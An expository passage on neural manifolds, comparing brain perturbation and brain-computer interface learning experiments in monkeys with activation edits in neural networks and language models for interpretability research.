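The activity of neurons in one part of the brain tends to rise and fall together, so it also varies in far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Neuroscientists can impose other patterns, for example with optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically modified neurons. Switching on a whole group of neurons at once may produce a pattern the brain never produces by itself.

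*Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* (Jazayeri and Afraz, 2017) offers a geometric framework for interpreting perturbation experiments on the brain, in which it matters whether a perturbation stays within the brain's natural patterns of activity. A perturbation within the manifold can test what a natural pattern does. One outside it can still show that a group of neurons can affect behaviour, but it is much harder to tell from this what those neurons normally contribute. Grant and colleagues later made a similar argument about neural networks.

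Experiments with brain-computer interfaces show how strongly a brain tends to keep to its usual patterns of activity. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) let monkeys move a cursor with the activity of neurons in their motor cortex. They first estimated a ten-dimensional manifold from this activity, then changed the rule that translated activity into cursor movement. Some of the new rules required only patterns within the manifold, and others required patterns outside it.

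Suppose two neurons always fire at the same rate. A monkey could quickly learn to move a cursor that follows the sum of their rates, because it already produces patterns with high and low sums. If the cursor followed the difference between the rates, the monkey would first have to break the link between the neurons. In the real experiment, the monkeys usually adapted within hours to cursor rules that used patterns within the manifold, but made much less progress with rules that required patterns outside it.

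Monkeys can overcome this limit with practice. In *New neural activity patterns emerge with long-term learning*, Oby, Golub and colleagues (2019) trained monkeys for several days on rules that required patterns outside the manifold. The monkeys improved, and their neurons began to produce new patterns. A manifold estimated on one day therefore describes what the brain currently does, and can leave out patterns it could learn to produce.

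Both experiments test which patterns an animal can learn to produce, not what happens when a researcher imposes one, so they are only indirect evidence about edits to a neural network. A language model with fixed weights also cannot adapt to an edit through days of practice.

Neural networks have one advantage over brains for settling such questions, because a researcher can rerun a network on exactly the same input with different edits. In the example with two features, the researcher can try (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in turn, then look for real texts that produce activations close to the two unnatural ones and check whether the network responds to those texts as it did to the edits.
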